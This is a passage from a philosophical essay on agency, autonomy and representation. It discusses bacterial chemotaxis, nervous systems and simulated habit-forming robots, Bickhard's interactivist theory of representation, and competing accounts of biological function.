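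A programmer could remove the difference in behaviour by making the robot seek light only when its battery is low. If the robot had a solar panel, the light would supply the energy for finding more light, much as food does for the bacterium. The differences in organization would remain whatever the program, because the robot would still not make or repair its panel, wheels or sensor.

For Barandiaran and Moreno, these differences determine whose goal the behaviour serves. The robot's goal, like a thermostat's, comes from the people who made it or use it. On this view, a bacterium that spends its energy swimming toward MeAsp does badly by a standard set by its own need for food, while a robot that drives to the wrong lamp fails only by the standard of whoever wanted it to go somewhere else. An observer could not detect this difference from the two useless journeys in the table alone, and the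 bacterium's classic pathway is no better than the robot's program at correcting the mistake.

### Whether metabolism has to do the steering

The versions of the theory differ on the classic pathway. The receptors, CheA and CheY fit Moreno's description of a partly independent regulatory subsystem well, and Adler's findings are roughly what one would expect from that description. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a system acts as an agent when it is driven by a local mechanism working in isolation, and the bacterium in their table of cases swims under the influence of its metabolism. For them, a cell that steered by the classic pathway alone would at best be a doubtful case of agency.

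The results are reversed for the simulated bacterium of 2010. It meets Barandiaran and colleagues' criterion because its metabolism steers it directly, but it fails Moreno's test because it has no separate regulator. Chemotaxis is weak evidence for the theory as a whole, because some version of the theory would fit whichever mechanism biologists found, and the theorists had bacteria in mind when they wrote their definitions.

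Chemotaxis supports some of the theory's claims better than others. *E. coli*'s swimming clearly depends on its self-maintenance, since metabolism builds and powers the motors. Militello also describes self-maintenance as depending on swimming, but this dependence is looser, because strains that could not perform chemotaxis still grew and spread in Krembel and colleagues' gel. A bacterium must take in food, but swimming toward it matters mainly when food is scattered.

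The claim that a bacterium regulates its swimming by its own norms is well supported only where metabolism influences the steering. In the results for oxygen, glycerol and *A. brasilense*, what a chemical does for the cell affects whether the cell swims toward it. The classic pathway is poor evidence that the cell's needs guide its swimming, because the response would be the same whatever the cell needed. The pathway does usually serve those needs, and a defender of the theory can treat swimming toward MeAsp as an agent's mistake, but neither point shows that the needs guide the response.

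Experiments could measure how much metabolism contributes to *E. coli*'s steering. Egbert proposes starving some bacteria and overfeeding others, then releasing them in the same gradient. Both groups should move toward the same place in the same way if only the receptors matter, but their patterns of movement should differ if metabolism affects steering. A clear difference would show that bacteria steer partly by their own condition. It would not show that a system has to maintain itself to do so, because a robot that checks its battery does the same. To exclude the robot, the theory needs a further argument that a low battery is a problem only for the robot's owner, while starvation is a problem for the bacterium itself.

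## Nervous systems that run partly independently of metabolism

*E. coli* can steer by letting CheY drift from its receptors to its motors because the cell is only about 2 micrometres long. The time a molecule takes to drift grows with the square of the distance. If CheY crosses 2 micrometres in a tenth of a second, it would need about 17 minutes to cross 200 micrometres and more than a day to cross 2 millimetres, so even an animal the size of a flea could not coordinate its legs this way.

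### Why chemical control fails in larger bodies

Slow diffusion is one of three limits that Barandiaran and Moreno identify for agents that control their movements chemically. Another is that signalling reactions can interfere with metabolism. They occur inside the same cell as the reactions that keep it alive, so a cell can add only so many before they disturb one another. The third is that a body's moving parts must work together for it to get anywhere, and a chemical that spreads in all directions cannot make one part push while another holds still.

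*Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, faces all three. It is roughly a hundred times as long as *E. coli* and swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs called cilia. Diffusion would be far too slow to coordinate them, so it uses electricity. When it bumps into something, calcium channels in its membrane open, the resulting voltage change spreads over its surface, and the cilia reverse their beat so that it backs away. The signal is fast, but because it spreads evenly over the whole surface, it allows only a few kinds of manoeuvre.

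According to Barandiaran and Moreno, neurons overcame this limit when they appeared in some animals about 600 million years ago. A neuron has branches that carry electrical signals to particular cells, so a signal can quickly reach one muscle without reaching its neighbour. These connections can change with experience. Muscles, skeletons and new body shapes evolved along with nervous systems.

The argument applies to fast, flexible movement, not to large bodies in general. A tree manages its exchanges with its surroundings without neurons, but mostly by growing. An explanation of how its roots find water therefore has to include how fast its cells divide, whereas an explanation of how a cat catches a bird can usually leave cell division out.

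### Hierarchical decoupling

Barandiaran and Moreno call the relation between metabolism and the nervous system hierarchical decoupling. It is hierarchical because metabolism builds the nervous system and supplies its energy, and decoupled because metabolism does not determine what the nervous system does from moment to moment. Neurons signal by letting ions through their membranes, which interferes little with the chemistry inside them. A vast number of patterns of neural activity are also possible for any given state of the animal's digestion or circulation. A bacterium's chemotaxis pathway is also partly separate from its metabolism, but both consist of the same sort of chemistry.

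Barandiaran and Moreno also describe how one could recognize such a decoupling. Suppose a scientist wants to predict what some neurons in a cat's brain will do in the next tenth of a second, while the cat stalks a bird. She could measure the sugar and oxygen in those neurons and the state of the cat's liver and gut. Or she could measure the activity of other neurons, what the cat sees and how it is moving. They expect the second set of measurements to predict much better. They offer this to explain what decoupling means, not as an experimental result.

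How well each set predicts probably depends on the timescale. Over several hours, the cat's blood sugar may predict well whether it hunts at all. Some brain scanners infer neural activity from blood oxygen, but the change in oxygen follows the activity by seconds and reflects a very large number of neurons. The decoupling therefore seems to hold best for fine detail over short periods, which is where the control of movement depends on it.

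A nerve's effect on a muscle also depends very little on the energy the nerve delivers. The pattern of its pulses causes the muscle to release its own stored energy. Barandiaran and Moreno compare this to a cable between two computers, where the sequence of voltage changes matters and the amount of electrical energy does not. They therefore describe neural activity as informational, though they do not mean that it represents anything.

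The comparison with computers shows a weakness in using prediction as a test. The position on the board predicts a chess program's next move far better than the voltage of the power supply does. By that standard, every working computer has a control layer decoupled from its energy source. The test can detect this decoupling but not the hierarchy, which also depends on what built the layer and whether the layer does anything for its builder.

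### Hunger, pain and the limits set by the body

The decoupling is only local. A cat whose behaviour never brought it food would die, and so would its nervous system, so over longer periods the nervous system's activity has to meet metabolic demands. Barandiaran and Moreno call this a global coupling. Hunger, pain, pleasure and other body signals help maintain this coupling by changing the overall activity of the nervous system, often through substances such as dopamine that alter how neurons affect one another. Hunger can make a cat more likely to hunt, but it does not determine where the cat puts its paws.

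That detail has to come from something else, and part of it comes from anatomy. The roundworm *C. elegans* has exactly 302 neurons and about 5,000 connections, in nearly the same arrangement in every worm. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that in most other nervous systems, anatomy and body signals together don't determine enough of the neural activity, so the activity has to organize itself. In some small circuits, neurons produce a steady rhythm through their effects on one another. Other patterns also involve the body and the world. For example, each step an animal takes changes what it senses, which influences the next step.

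They conclude from this that although the cat as a whole is an autonomous agent, its viability boundaries are "externally defined" relative to its sensing and moving. This is awkward for a theory in which agents have their own norms. Low blood sugar is bad for the cat because of what its metabolism requires, not because of any pattern of activity in its brain. The part of the cat that controls its behaviour thus gets its standards from the rest of the body, somewhat as a thermostat gets its target from whoever sets the dial. Unlike a badly set thermostat, which goes on working, a brain that keeps failing to meet the body's standards dies.

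Barandiaran and Moreno use the same distinction to criticize robots. A robot has a body whose shape, joints and sensors affect how it moves. But it lacks what they call biological embodiment, because its body has no needs that its behaviour must meet for it to continue existing. They suggest that researchers could instead build agents that maintain the organization of their own behaviour. The norms would then arise in the layer that controls behaviour, not only in the body.

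### Habits that sustain themselves

This idea is called sensorimotor autonomy, the self-maintenance of a pattern of behaviour rather than of a living body. Nail-biting, for example, does nothing for a person's metabolism, so her bodily needs do not explain why it lasts for decades. The habit may last because each repetition strengthens the neural connections that produce it, which makes another repetition more likely. It can also weaken if something prevents it for long enough, so the conditions it needs to persist are different from those the person needs to survive.

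Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across a field. The more people walk on the path, the less grass grows there, and the more likely others are to take it. They simulated a simple robot, without modelling any neurons, to test whether its behaviour could maintain itself in this way.

At each moment, the robot's sensor readings and motor settings define a point in a space with one dimension, scaled from 0 to 1, for each sensor and motor. As the robot moves, its controller creates records that Egbert and Barandiaran call nodes. Each node stores a point in this space, how the readings and settings were changing there, and a weight that starts at 0. When the robot's state later comes near that point, the node makes the motors change as they did before and pulls the state toward the node. The motors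 follow an average of the nearby nodes' influences, in which heavier nodes count for more.

The weight *w* of a node changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000s²))

where *s* is the distance between the node and the robot's present state. When the robot is exactly at the node, *d* is 1 and the node gains 9 units of weight per unit of time. Beyond a distance of about 0.054, the node loses weight. If the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly at the node and the rest far away, the weight would stay the same. A node's influence is proportional to 2/(1 + exp(−0.0025w)), so a node that the robot leaves alone for 1,000 units of time keeps only about 15 per cent of its original influence. The controller adds new nodes only where the existing ones are sparse or weak.

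They ran three experiments with robots near a light:

| Robot | How it started | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One motor and one light sensor, on a line | an outside controller moved it back and forth for 20 units of time | it kept moving back and forth at about the same distance from the light, and returned to this after the experimenters moved it |
| Two wheels and two light sensors, on a flat surface | outside controllers made it approach the light directly, approach it in a wiggle, or avoid it, for 100 units of time | it continued in the style of its training for longer than unused nodes would have remained effective |
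| The same two-wheeled robot | no training, but 5,000 nodes along 100 random paths through its space of states | it settled into repeated patterns, such as circling the light in a square with rounded corners |

In the third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran sorted the robot's paths into five groups by eye. Each pattern kept the robot within a certain range of distances from the light, so the patterns were not purely random. Some habits did not last. For example, one robot turned in tight loops that drifted closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where other nodes began to control its movement. One habit could also prevent another from forming, because a robot that always avoided the light would never encounter the conditions in which a habit near the light could develop.

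The second experiment is the best evidence that the behaviour maintains itself, but it does not show that stronger weights are the reason, because Egbert and Barandiaran do not report a run without reinforcement. Under their equations, a habit might survive for some time without reinforcement, since the controller replaces weakened nodes with new ones that record whatever the robot is doing. The habit would still depend on its own performance, but it would last by being copied rather than strengthened.

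### Whether a habit meets the definition of an agent

Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit can be an agent. Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, addresses this question by applying the 2009 definition of agency to a simulation of this kind. He argues that certain structures in it are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them survive. He then compares this adaptation with the two kinds of chemotaxis that he and his colleagues had distinguished by whether they depend on the state of the metabolism.

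The claim of individuality is easy to understand in the 2014 model, where the nodes produce the behaviour and the behaviour maintains the nodes. The habit includes more than the nodes, because it would disappear if the robot could no longer perform it. The nodes also modulate the robot's coupling with the light by changing how its motors respond to its sensors, which is the sort of asymmetry the definition requires.

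It is less clear whether the habit acts by its own norms, because it may respond as little to its own condition as a bacterium that steers by the classic pathway alone. In the 2014 model, if all the nodes near the robot's present state have weakened equally, their weights cancel out of the average, so a habit close to disappearing would steer the robot just as a healthy one would. The habit's condition affects the steering only where some nodes are stronger than others, because the nodes in regular use count for more in the average. The controller also adds new nodes where existing ones are weak, which is a form of repair. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that a habit can be an individual than to the claim that it regulates itself by its own needs.

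*Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) reports Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese's criticism that such models are too minimal and that an artificial agent needs an increasingly complex network of habits. It also describes a theory of such networks by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran. Bouncing a basketball, for example, involves pushing the ball down, getting ready for it to return and receiving it. Each part leaves the ball and the hand in the right position for the next. In a full sensorimotor agent, many activities would support one another in this way. An action would be good or bad according to whether it helped to keep the whole network going, so a good action could still be bad for the body.

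The robot in the 2022 simulation has a controller made of linked units, only one of which is active at a time. Each unit stores past movements that led from one set of states to another, and the controller strengthens or weakens these according to how well they support the whole network. The robot learned to distinguish between objects, a task that Randall Beer had studied in the 1990s using controllers produced by artificial evolution. In such research, the experimenter decides what counts as success. The 2022 robot needed no outside score, but its designers still supplied the standard, because they gave it the network in advance and built the standard into the controller.

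### Whether a control layer needs a metabolism

These ideas suggest how an artificial system might be an agent without a metabolism. In animals, the layer that controls behaviour runs largely on its own dynamics but needs metabolism for its structure and energy. If the source of the energy makes no difference to what the layer does, the energy could come from a power station. The layer would also need its own norms, which could come from a network of habits that has to keep performing its activities to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition allows this because it does not require an agent to be alive.

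One could reply that a nervous system partly decoupled from metabolism still depends on it. An animal's body builds and feeds its nervous system, and constrains it through anatomy, hunger and pain. On this view, the nervous system is no precedent for an agent without a metabolism, because it has never existed without one.

This reply needs a further step, because artificial controllers also have something that builds, feeds and constrains them.

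| | Nervous system of an animal | Controller of the simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| What builds it | the animal's own body | programmers and chip factories |
| What feeds it | the animal's own metabolism | a power station |
| What constrains it | anatomy and body signals | the program and the simulated surroundings |
| What happens to its supplier if it keeps failing | the body dies | nothing |

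The last row matters most. An animal's nervous system helps to maintain the body that maintains it, but nothing the simulated robot does helps to keep the power station running. For someone who thinks that all norms come from a living body, this difference is enough to rule out the robot as an agent. But a habit such as nail-biting doesn't help to maintain the body either, and if it has norms of its own, they cannot come from helping the body survive. A defender of artificial agency could say that the computer makes the simulated habit possible without determining what that habit needs, just as the body does for nail-biting.

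However, the two habits are at risk for different reasons. Neural connections are made of material that breaks down and that the body has to keep replacing. The simulated nodes weaken because Egbert and Barandiaran wrote a rule that subtracts 1 from every weight per unit of time. Without that rule, the nodes would last indefinitely, whether or not the robot used them. The programmers therefore chose to put the simulated habit at risk, and arguably they also chose the norms that depend on that risk.

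This objection applies to the simulations but not to every possible machine. An engineer could build a controller from material that wore away unless the machine's own behaviour renewed it. Its habits could then fade without anyone writing a rule for it. The engineer would still have chosen the material, so the resulting norms would belong to the machine only if a norm can be a system's own when someone else designed the conditions that produce it.

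## Recursive self-maintenance and the origin of representation

A system can fail by its own norms without being mistaken about anything. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, tries to explain how the capacity to be mistaken arose from this kind of failure. His theory, interactivism, mainly concerns representation, which here means any state or activity that is about something and can be true or false.

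### From a flame to a bacterium

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, calls a candle flame self-maintenant because it helps maintain the conditions it needs. But a flame can only burn, so it can't switch to another activity when the wax runs low.

In an example that Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, a bacterium switches from swimming to tumbling when it is swimming toward less sugar. This switch lets the cell keep maintaining itself as its circumstances change. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintenant because it maintains its own capacity for self-maintenance.

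In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard lists what recursive self-maintenance requires. The system must distinguish between conditions, have at least two activities that help it in different conditions, and have a mechanism that switches between those activities. The mechanism must change much more slowly than the activities it controls, and metabolism repairs it. Bickhard also imagines a cell that "burns" sulphur through complex metabolic processes and does nothing else. This cell would maintain its own machinery without being recursively self-maintenant, so his theory also allows constitutive autonomy with almost no ability to adjust to the surroundings.

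### How an activity can be false

The argument from self-maintenance to representation has five steps:

1. An activity serves a function for a far-from-equilibrium system when it helps to maintain the conditions the system needs.
2. An activity serves its function only in certain circumstances. Swimming up a gradient helps a bacterium only if the gradient leads to something it can use.
3. A system that starts an activity therefore depends on those circumstances. Bickhard calls this dependence a functional presupposition.
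4. Some of the circumstances lie outside the system, so the presupposition is partly about the environment. In effect, the system treats its present surroundings as a place where the activity will work.
5. The surroundings may not be such a place, in which case the presupposition is false.

None of these steps requires an image or symbol of sugar inside the cell. Bickhard distinguishes contact with the environment from content. When sugar binds to a receptor, the cell's internal state changes, and this separates one kind of surroundings from another. He calls this contact and does not count it as representation. Content arises only with what the cell does next and what that activity presupposes.

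Suppose a bacterium's sugar receptor also binds saccharin, a sweetener from which the cell gets no energy. The cell swims up a gradient of saccharin as if it were sugar, much as *E. coli* swims toward MeAsp. Its contact with the surroundings is the same as it would be with sugar. The content is mistaken because swimming up this gradient presupposes that doing so will help maintain the cell, and it will not.

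The example also shows that the theory has two standards of failure. An activity can fail to contribute to self-maintenance, or it can fail to go as anticipated. Bickhard writes that an anticipation is falsified for the organism itself when the interaction goes outside the range for which the organism is prepared. As the cell climbs the saccharin gradient, more and more molecules bind to the receptor, so nothing unusual happens in the cell's steering mechanism.

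| Gradient and cell | Does swimming help to maintain the cell? | Does the receptor signal rise as it would with sugar? | Can the cell detect a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, cell steers by its receptor | yes | yes | there is none to detect |
| Saccharin, cell steers by its receptor | no | yes | no |
| Saccharin, cell also checks whether its energy rises | no | yes | yes |

The cell in the last row could stop following its receptor if the expected energy did not arrive. Saccharin would never attract the bacteria that Egbert and colleagues simulated, because only the bacteria's metabolism steers them. In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard accepts that only "some sufficiently complex creatures" can detect their own errors. On his view, the cell in the middle row can be wrong without being able to detect it.

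### The case against encodings

According to many theories, a brain state represents a thing because it corresponds to that thing, through a causal connection, a statistical one or a shared structure. Bickhard thinks these theories treat all representation as a kind of code, a view he calls encodingism. He has no objection to actual codes. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for "s", which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the dots stand for "s" only to people who already know the dots, the letters and the rule that connects them.

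He argues that this does not depend on the code being a human convention. Physicists can learn about fusion in the sun from the number of neutrinos that a detector in a mine counts, and the connection is entirely natural. But they can do so only because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and the relation between the two. A code gets its content from other representations, so if every representation were a code, that content would have no source.

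There are also too many correspondences. When a person looks at a table, the activity in her brain is causally connected to the table, but also to the light that reaches her eyes, the table as it was a moment ago, the tree that supplied the wood and the sunlight that fed the tree. Something has to determine which of these the activity represents.

Error raises a further problem. If a representation exists only when the right correspondence exists, and that correspondence makes it correct, then no representation can be false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposed solution is that mistaken uses of a representation depend on correct ones, but not the other way round. When someone takes a horse for a cow on a dark night, the horse triggers the person's "cow" representation only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did.

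Bickhard answers with the example of a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The poison fits the receptor only because the neurotransmitter does, and not vice versa, so the example meets Fodor's condition. Yet Bickhard sees at best a functional error here, not a false representation.

This is a good counterexample to Fodor, but it is awkward for the saccharin case, because saccharin also fits a receptor that normally binds something else. Bickhard's theory suggests a way to distinguish the two cases, since the bacterium is a whole organism acting on its environment, while the nerve cell is part of an animal and its response presupposes conditions inside the animal's body. But a nerve cell also maintains itself, and the fluid around it is its environment. So whether the poisoned cell misrepresents anything seems to depend on whether the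 cell or the animal counts as the system.

A defender of correspondence can also reject the comparison with Morse code. On Fodor's theory, a brain state's causal relations give it content even if nobody reads the state or knows about those relations. Bickhard responds that the organism has no access to content of this kind and so could never use it to discover a mistake.

### Errors that the system itself can detect

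An observer can see that a frog has snapped at a shadow instead of a fly, but the frog can learn from the mistake only if something in the frog registers it. Bickhard therefore requires a theory of representation to explain how a system can detect at least some of its own errors. He argues that theories which base content on evolution or past learning fail this requirement because a frog cannot inspect its history, and that Fodor's theory fails it because a frog cannot examine what would have happened if there had been no flies.

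According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can meet such a requirement. To check a belief, a person would have to compare it with the world, but she has access to the world only through other beliefs and perceptions. Bickhard replies that the comparison can take place within the system. When the frog flicks its tongue, it is prepared to swallow. If no fly arrives, its own processes do not continue in the way it was prepared for, and it can register this without an independent view of the fly.

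The frog cannot tell from the failure whether the fly escaped or was never there, and in a case like the saccharin gradient there may be no sign of failure. These limits do not refute Bickhard, who requires only that error detection sometimes works.

But his requirement is less damaging to correspondence theories than he suggests. Suppose a state in the frog's brain corresponds to flies and leads the frog to expect food. If the food often failed to arrive, the connection between the state and the expectation could weaken, and the frog would then learn from its errors by means of a correspondence. Bickhard's own notion of contact gives correspondence a similar role. The requirement counts against correspondence as a complete theory of representation, but correspondence could still be part of one.

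### The dispute with enactivism

In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) compares his theory with enactivism. Both began around 1970 with the idea that cognition is closely connected to life. Like Barandiaran and Moreno, he objects that autopoiesis focuses on what happens inside the system, and he thinks later enactivist definitions still do. These definitions treat the flow of energy and matter as something an organism needs, whereas he thinks an organism consists of the interactions that keep this flow going.

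He also doubts that every living process forms a distinct individual. Crabgrass spreads by runners, some alive, some dead and some decaying, and there may be no fact about how many plants are in the field. If he is right, recursive self-maintenance can occur where it is unclear whether Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality is met.

Bickhard criticizes adaptivity as an "ad hoc" addition by Di Paolo to the theory. He sees a conflict between autopoiesis, which is all or nothing, and adaptivity, which comes in degrees. This objection seems too strong, since an engine either runs or does not, yet can be more or less efficient while it runs. Bickhard also makes an addition of his own, because recursive self-maintenance requires a switching mechanism, which a flame lacks even though it maintains itself. He can fairly claim, though, that he defines both levels of self-maintenance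 by the same relation between a system and the conditions it needs.

Adaptivity is also more demanding than recursive self-maintenance in one respect. The bacterium that steers by its receptor alone is recursively self-maintenant because it switches activities in a way that usually helps it. But it does not meet Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity in the saccharin gradient, because it cannot detect that its energy is running out.

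Bickhard also complains that enactivists apply words such as "precarious" and "sense-making" to organisms from an observer's standpoint, without explaining how anything comes to matter to the organism. But the definition he quotes gives "precarious" a factual meaning, that the component processes would tend to run down outside the network. It is also fair to ask why helping a system to last should count as a norm. As *Living systems* points out, nobody says that a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Bickhard agrees that a system need not have an interest in its own existence, so his account of norms has to work without assuming one.

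Bickhard and the enactivists differ most over representation. Many enactivists reject it. Bickhard shares their objections to encodings, but he argues that they wrongly assume that if encodings cannot explain representation, organisms have none. He offers his own theory as the alternative they overlook.

### Whether the content is definite enough

It is hard to specify what the bacterium in the sugar gradient presupposes. It might presuppose that there is sugar ahead, or that there is something it can metabolize, but its success also requires that there is no poison, that the water is not about to freeze, and much else. Bickhard, in *Interactivism*, accepts that the list has no end. He holds that the conditions are implicit in the activity, and that the system does not have to represent each one. He considers this an advantage. In his view, trying to spell out such conditions gives rise to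 the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence of getting a program to take account of what is relevant without checking everything.

Bickhard gives a similar answer about the frog. Its survival depends on there usually being a fly where it flicks its tongue, but this is a fact about its surroundings, and the frog does not need to represent flies as flies. Bickhard therefore does not have to decide whether the frog represents a fly or a small dark moving thing, but this leaves the representation with rather little content, something like "a situation in which this will work".

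Even that is not fully definite. Suppose the bacterium climbs the saccharin gradient and happens to find sugar at the top. Swimming has then helped to maintain the bacterium, so the presupposition seems to have been true, though only by luck. If we judge the swimming a minute earlier, before the bacterium reaches the sugar, the presupposition is false. Bickhard mentions accidental contributions to stability as a challenge to his account of function but leaves his answer for other work.

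### Whether a presupposition is already a representation

A flame depends on oxygen, but it would be odd to say that it represents oxygen. Bickhard can exclude the flame because it does not select between activities. A seed is harder to exclude, because some seeds stay dormant in the cold and germinate when it gets warmer, and this switch between activities helps to maintain them. If a seed germinates during a warm week in January and then freezes, it has failed, but few people would say that it was wrong about the weather.

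Bickhard calls the bacterium's case only a minimal form of representing and gives a stronger example, a frog that could snap at either of two flies or at a worm, while the shadow of a hawk gives it a reason to jump into the water. To choose, the frog must keep track of what it could do, and Bickhard calls the states that do this indications. An indication can be false even if the frog never acts on it. If the frog jumps into the water and one of the flies was a speck of dirt, the indication that it could eat there was still false.

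This makes the frog a more convincing starting point for representation. The frog has a distinct internal state whose role is to indicate a possible action and which affects what the frog chooses, whereas the bacterium's presupposition is just a fact about when swimming helps. Someone who accepts Bickhard's account of the frog could reject his account of the bacterium and the seed without giving up much of the theory.

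### Absent and abstract things

An account of representation that begins with possible actions also has to cover things that are out of reach. Bickhard adapts the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget's example of a child's toy block. The block offers the child many possible actions, such as looking at one side, turning it over to see another, chewing it or dropping it. She can get from any of these to any other through intermediate actions. The whole group of possibilities also survives many changes, such as moving the block, though not burning it. If the block is in the toy box and the child is in the next room, she can still see its far side by walking back, opening the box and turning the block over.

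On this account, representing the block means keeping track of such a group of linked possibilities. The representation can be wrong when the block is absent. If the child's brother has taken the block, she discovers the error when she opens the box and cannot pick the block up.

Bickhard's example of representing something abstract is the number three. A control system that tries an action three times before giving up is an instance of three, but it does not represent three. A second system that interacts with the first, much as the first interacts with the world, could distinguish the first from a system that gives up after two attempts. Further levels could interact with the second in the same way.

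By Bickhard's distinction, telling these systems apart would only be contact. To represent three, the second system would also need expectations about what follows, for example that one more attempt makes four. The example shows where such expectations could come from, but it falls far short of explaining arithmetic. Extinct animals pose a different problem because nobody can interact with a living dinosaur. People can interact with fossils and books, but then the theory has to explain why their thoughts are about dinosaurs and not about bones and pages. Bickhard says that the block and the number are only a small part of what a theory of representation must explain.

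### Computers and robots

The earliest version of interactivism was a theory of abstract machines. In his 1973 dissertation, which he quotes in the comparison with enactivism, Bickhard considered two Moore machines, idealized devices with a finite number of states and an output for each. Each machine's outputs were the other's inputs. One machine stood for a system and the other for its environment, and the system "recognized" a situation if their exchange brought the system to one of its designated final states. Neither machine maintained itself. In 1980 Bickhard added anticipations that could be true or false, but he did not base norms on far-from-equilibrium systems until 1993.

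In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard calls the standard approaches to representation in computers logically incoherent. He objects that theorists of symbol-manipulating programs say a symbol designates something without explaining how the symbol could be wrong. He calls what happens in an artificial neural network a "trained transduction", in which the network learns to respond to certain inputs with certain patterns of activity. This gives it contact but no representational content. He adds that only an embodied agent can interact with its environment.

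Bickhard is less clear about robots, which have bodies. In one note to *Interactivism*, he says that the development of representation he describes also applies to artificial agents, including robots. In another, he says that whether an indication is true or false depends on norms, which arise in certain far-from-equilibrium processes. A robot that does not maintain itself would then have no norms by which its indications could be false.

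Bickhard's discussion of a toy car, an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins, suggests how he might deal with such a robot. A peg in the car follows a groove in a card and turns the wheels, and if the groove has the same shape as a maze, the car gets through. Bickhard points out that only the observer assumes the car is supposed to get through. If she wanted it to hit a certain wall, the same card would be wrong. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of argument to all machines. They hold that a machine has only purposes imposed from outside, and that true motivation can arise only in a system whose existence is precarious.

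The toy car is an easy case because it cannot detect an error by anyone's standard. A harder case is a robot that pushes a door and predicts that it will swing open. When the door stays shut, the sensors in the robot's arm register more resistance than its program predicted, and the robot pulls instead. It also stores the result, so that next time it pulls first. The program that repairs software similarly tries another change when a test fails.

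The robot has much of what Bickhard requires. It predicts a future interaction, has internal access to both the prediction and the result, and changes what it does next when the two differ. It can therefore detect without an observer that the door stayed shut, whereas the bacterium in the saccharin gradient starves without detecting any failure.

Bickhard also requires that content be normative for the system itself, and he would say that the robot fails this requirement. A mismatch between a prediction and a sensor reading is only a difference between two numbers until something makes one outcome the right one, and the designers, not the robot, wanted the door open. But this objection comes from his theory of norms, not from his argument about learning. The learning argument shows that a system must be able to compare what it anticipated with what happened, and the robot can do that without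 maintaining itself. To deny that the robot represents the door, he needs a separate argument that only self-maintenance can give a system norms of its own.

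## Where an agent's norms come from: its own organization, evolution or a designer

Barandiaran and Moreno make an argument of this kind that starts from a thermostat set to 23 °C. It turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. The thermostat corrects deviations from a goal, but the mechanism would work equally well at 18 °C. If the boiler broke and the room froze, the thermostat would still be on the wall, because its existence does not depend on holding the temperature that people chose for it.

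The human body also holds a temperature, about 37 °C, partly by shivering and sweating. The muscles, glands and nerves involved can function only within a narrow range of temperatures, and a body that gets much too hot or too cold dies. For Barandiaran and Moreno, a state that a system must maintain to exist is the system's own goal, or intrinsic norm. Even a cell too simple to detect that it was failing would have such a norm, whereas a thermostat detects and corrects failures by a standard that belongs to someone else.

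A condition of existence seems to be an intrinsic norm only for a system that keeps itself in existence by its own activity. Suppose a thermostat controls the cooling in a room full of computers, and its own circuits fail above 90 °C. It has to keep the room cool to survive, but it would be odd to say that this gives it a norm of its own, because unlike a body, it neither made its own parts nor repairs them.

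One can still ask why a condition of existence should count as a norm. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) write that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in a specific way because otherwise it would cease to exist. Ice must also stay below 0 °C or it will cease to exist, but ice that melts has not failed at anything. They answer that a self-maintaining system's activity affects whether the system continues, while ice does nothing to stay cold. This distinguishes a cell from ice but not from a candle flame, and their account implies that even a flame's activity has norms in this sense. The argument provides a standard that no observer chose, but it does not show that failure is bad for the system in the way hunger is bad for a person.

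### Functions from the present or from the past

Parts of a system can also succeed or fail. A biologist who says that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, explains why animals have hearts and also says what a heart is supposed to do. Mossio and colleagues derive both from the way the organism works now. On their account, a trait has a function in a system if it meets three conditions:

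1. The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces several distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen fails the second because the body doesn't make it, so it is useful to the body but has no function in it. A heart that cannot pump meets the second and third conditions but not the first, which makes it dysfunctional. A flame fails the third, so its parts have no functions. The contribution does not have to be essential. Sight has a function even though people can live without it, if they find other ways to get food and move around. A trait can also have a secondary function, as when a nose that warms inhaled air also holds up glasses.

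Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the main rival account, the selected-effects theory, in the 1980s. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour them. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. This makes malfunction easy to explain, because a heart that has never pumped properly still has that function if it belongs to a kind with the right history. But its function then doesn't depend on what it contributes to the body it is in, which Mossio and colleagues consider the theory's main weakness.

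The two accounts usually agree, but not always:

| Case | Organizational account | Selected-effects theory |
|---|---|---|
| A trait that natural selection favoured but that no longer helps the organism | it had a function but has lost it | it keeps its function, unless only recent selection counts |
| A new trait that helps to maintain the organism | it has a function | it has none yet |
| A cell that came together by chance and is identical to *E. coli* | its parts have functions | its parts have none |
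| A honeybee's sting, which kills the bee when she uses it on a mammal | it has no function within the bee, though it may have one in a larger system | it has the function of defending the colony |

The chance cell supports the organizational account, because the cell would swim, feed and die just as other bacteria do. But biologists do not doubt that the sting has a function, which supports the selected-effects theory.

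### Whether the organizational account is historical after all

Reproduction raises the same problem as the sting. A donkey's semen does nothing to keep the donkey alive, so it seems to have no function on the organizational account. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by enlarging the system to include parent and offspring. Semen helps to maintain this larger organization, which produces more semen.

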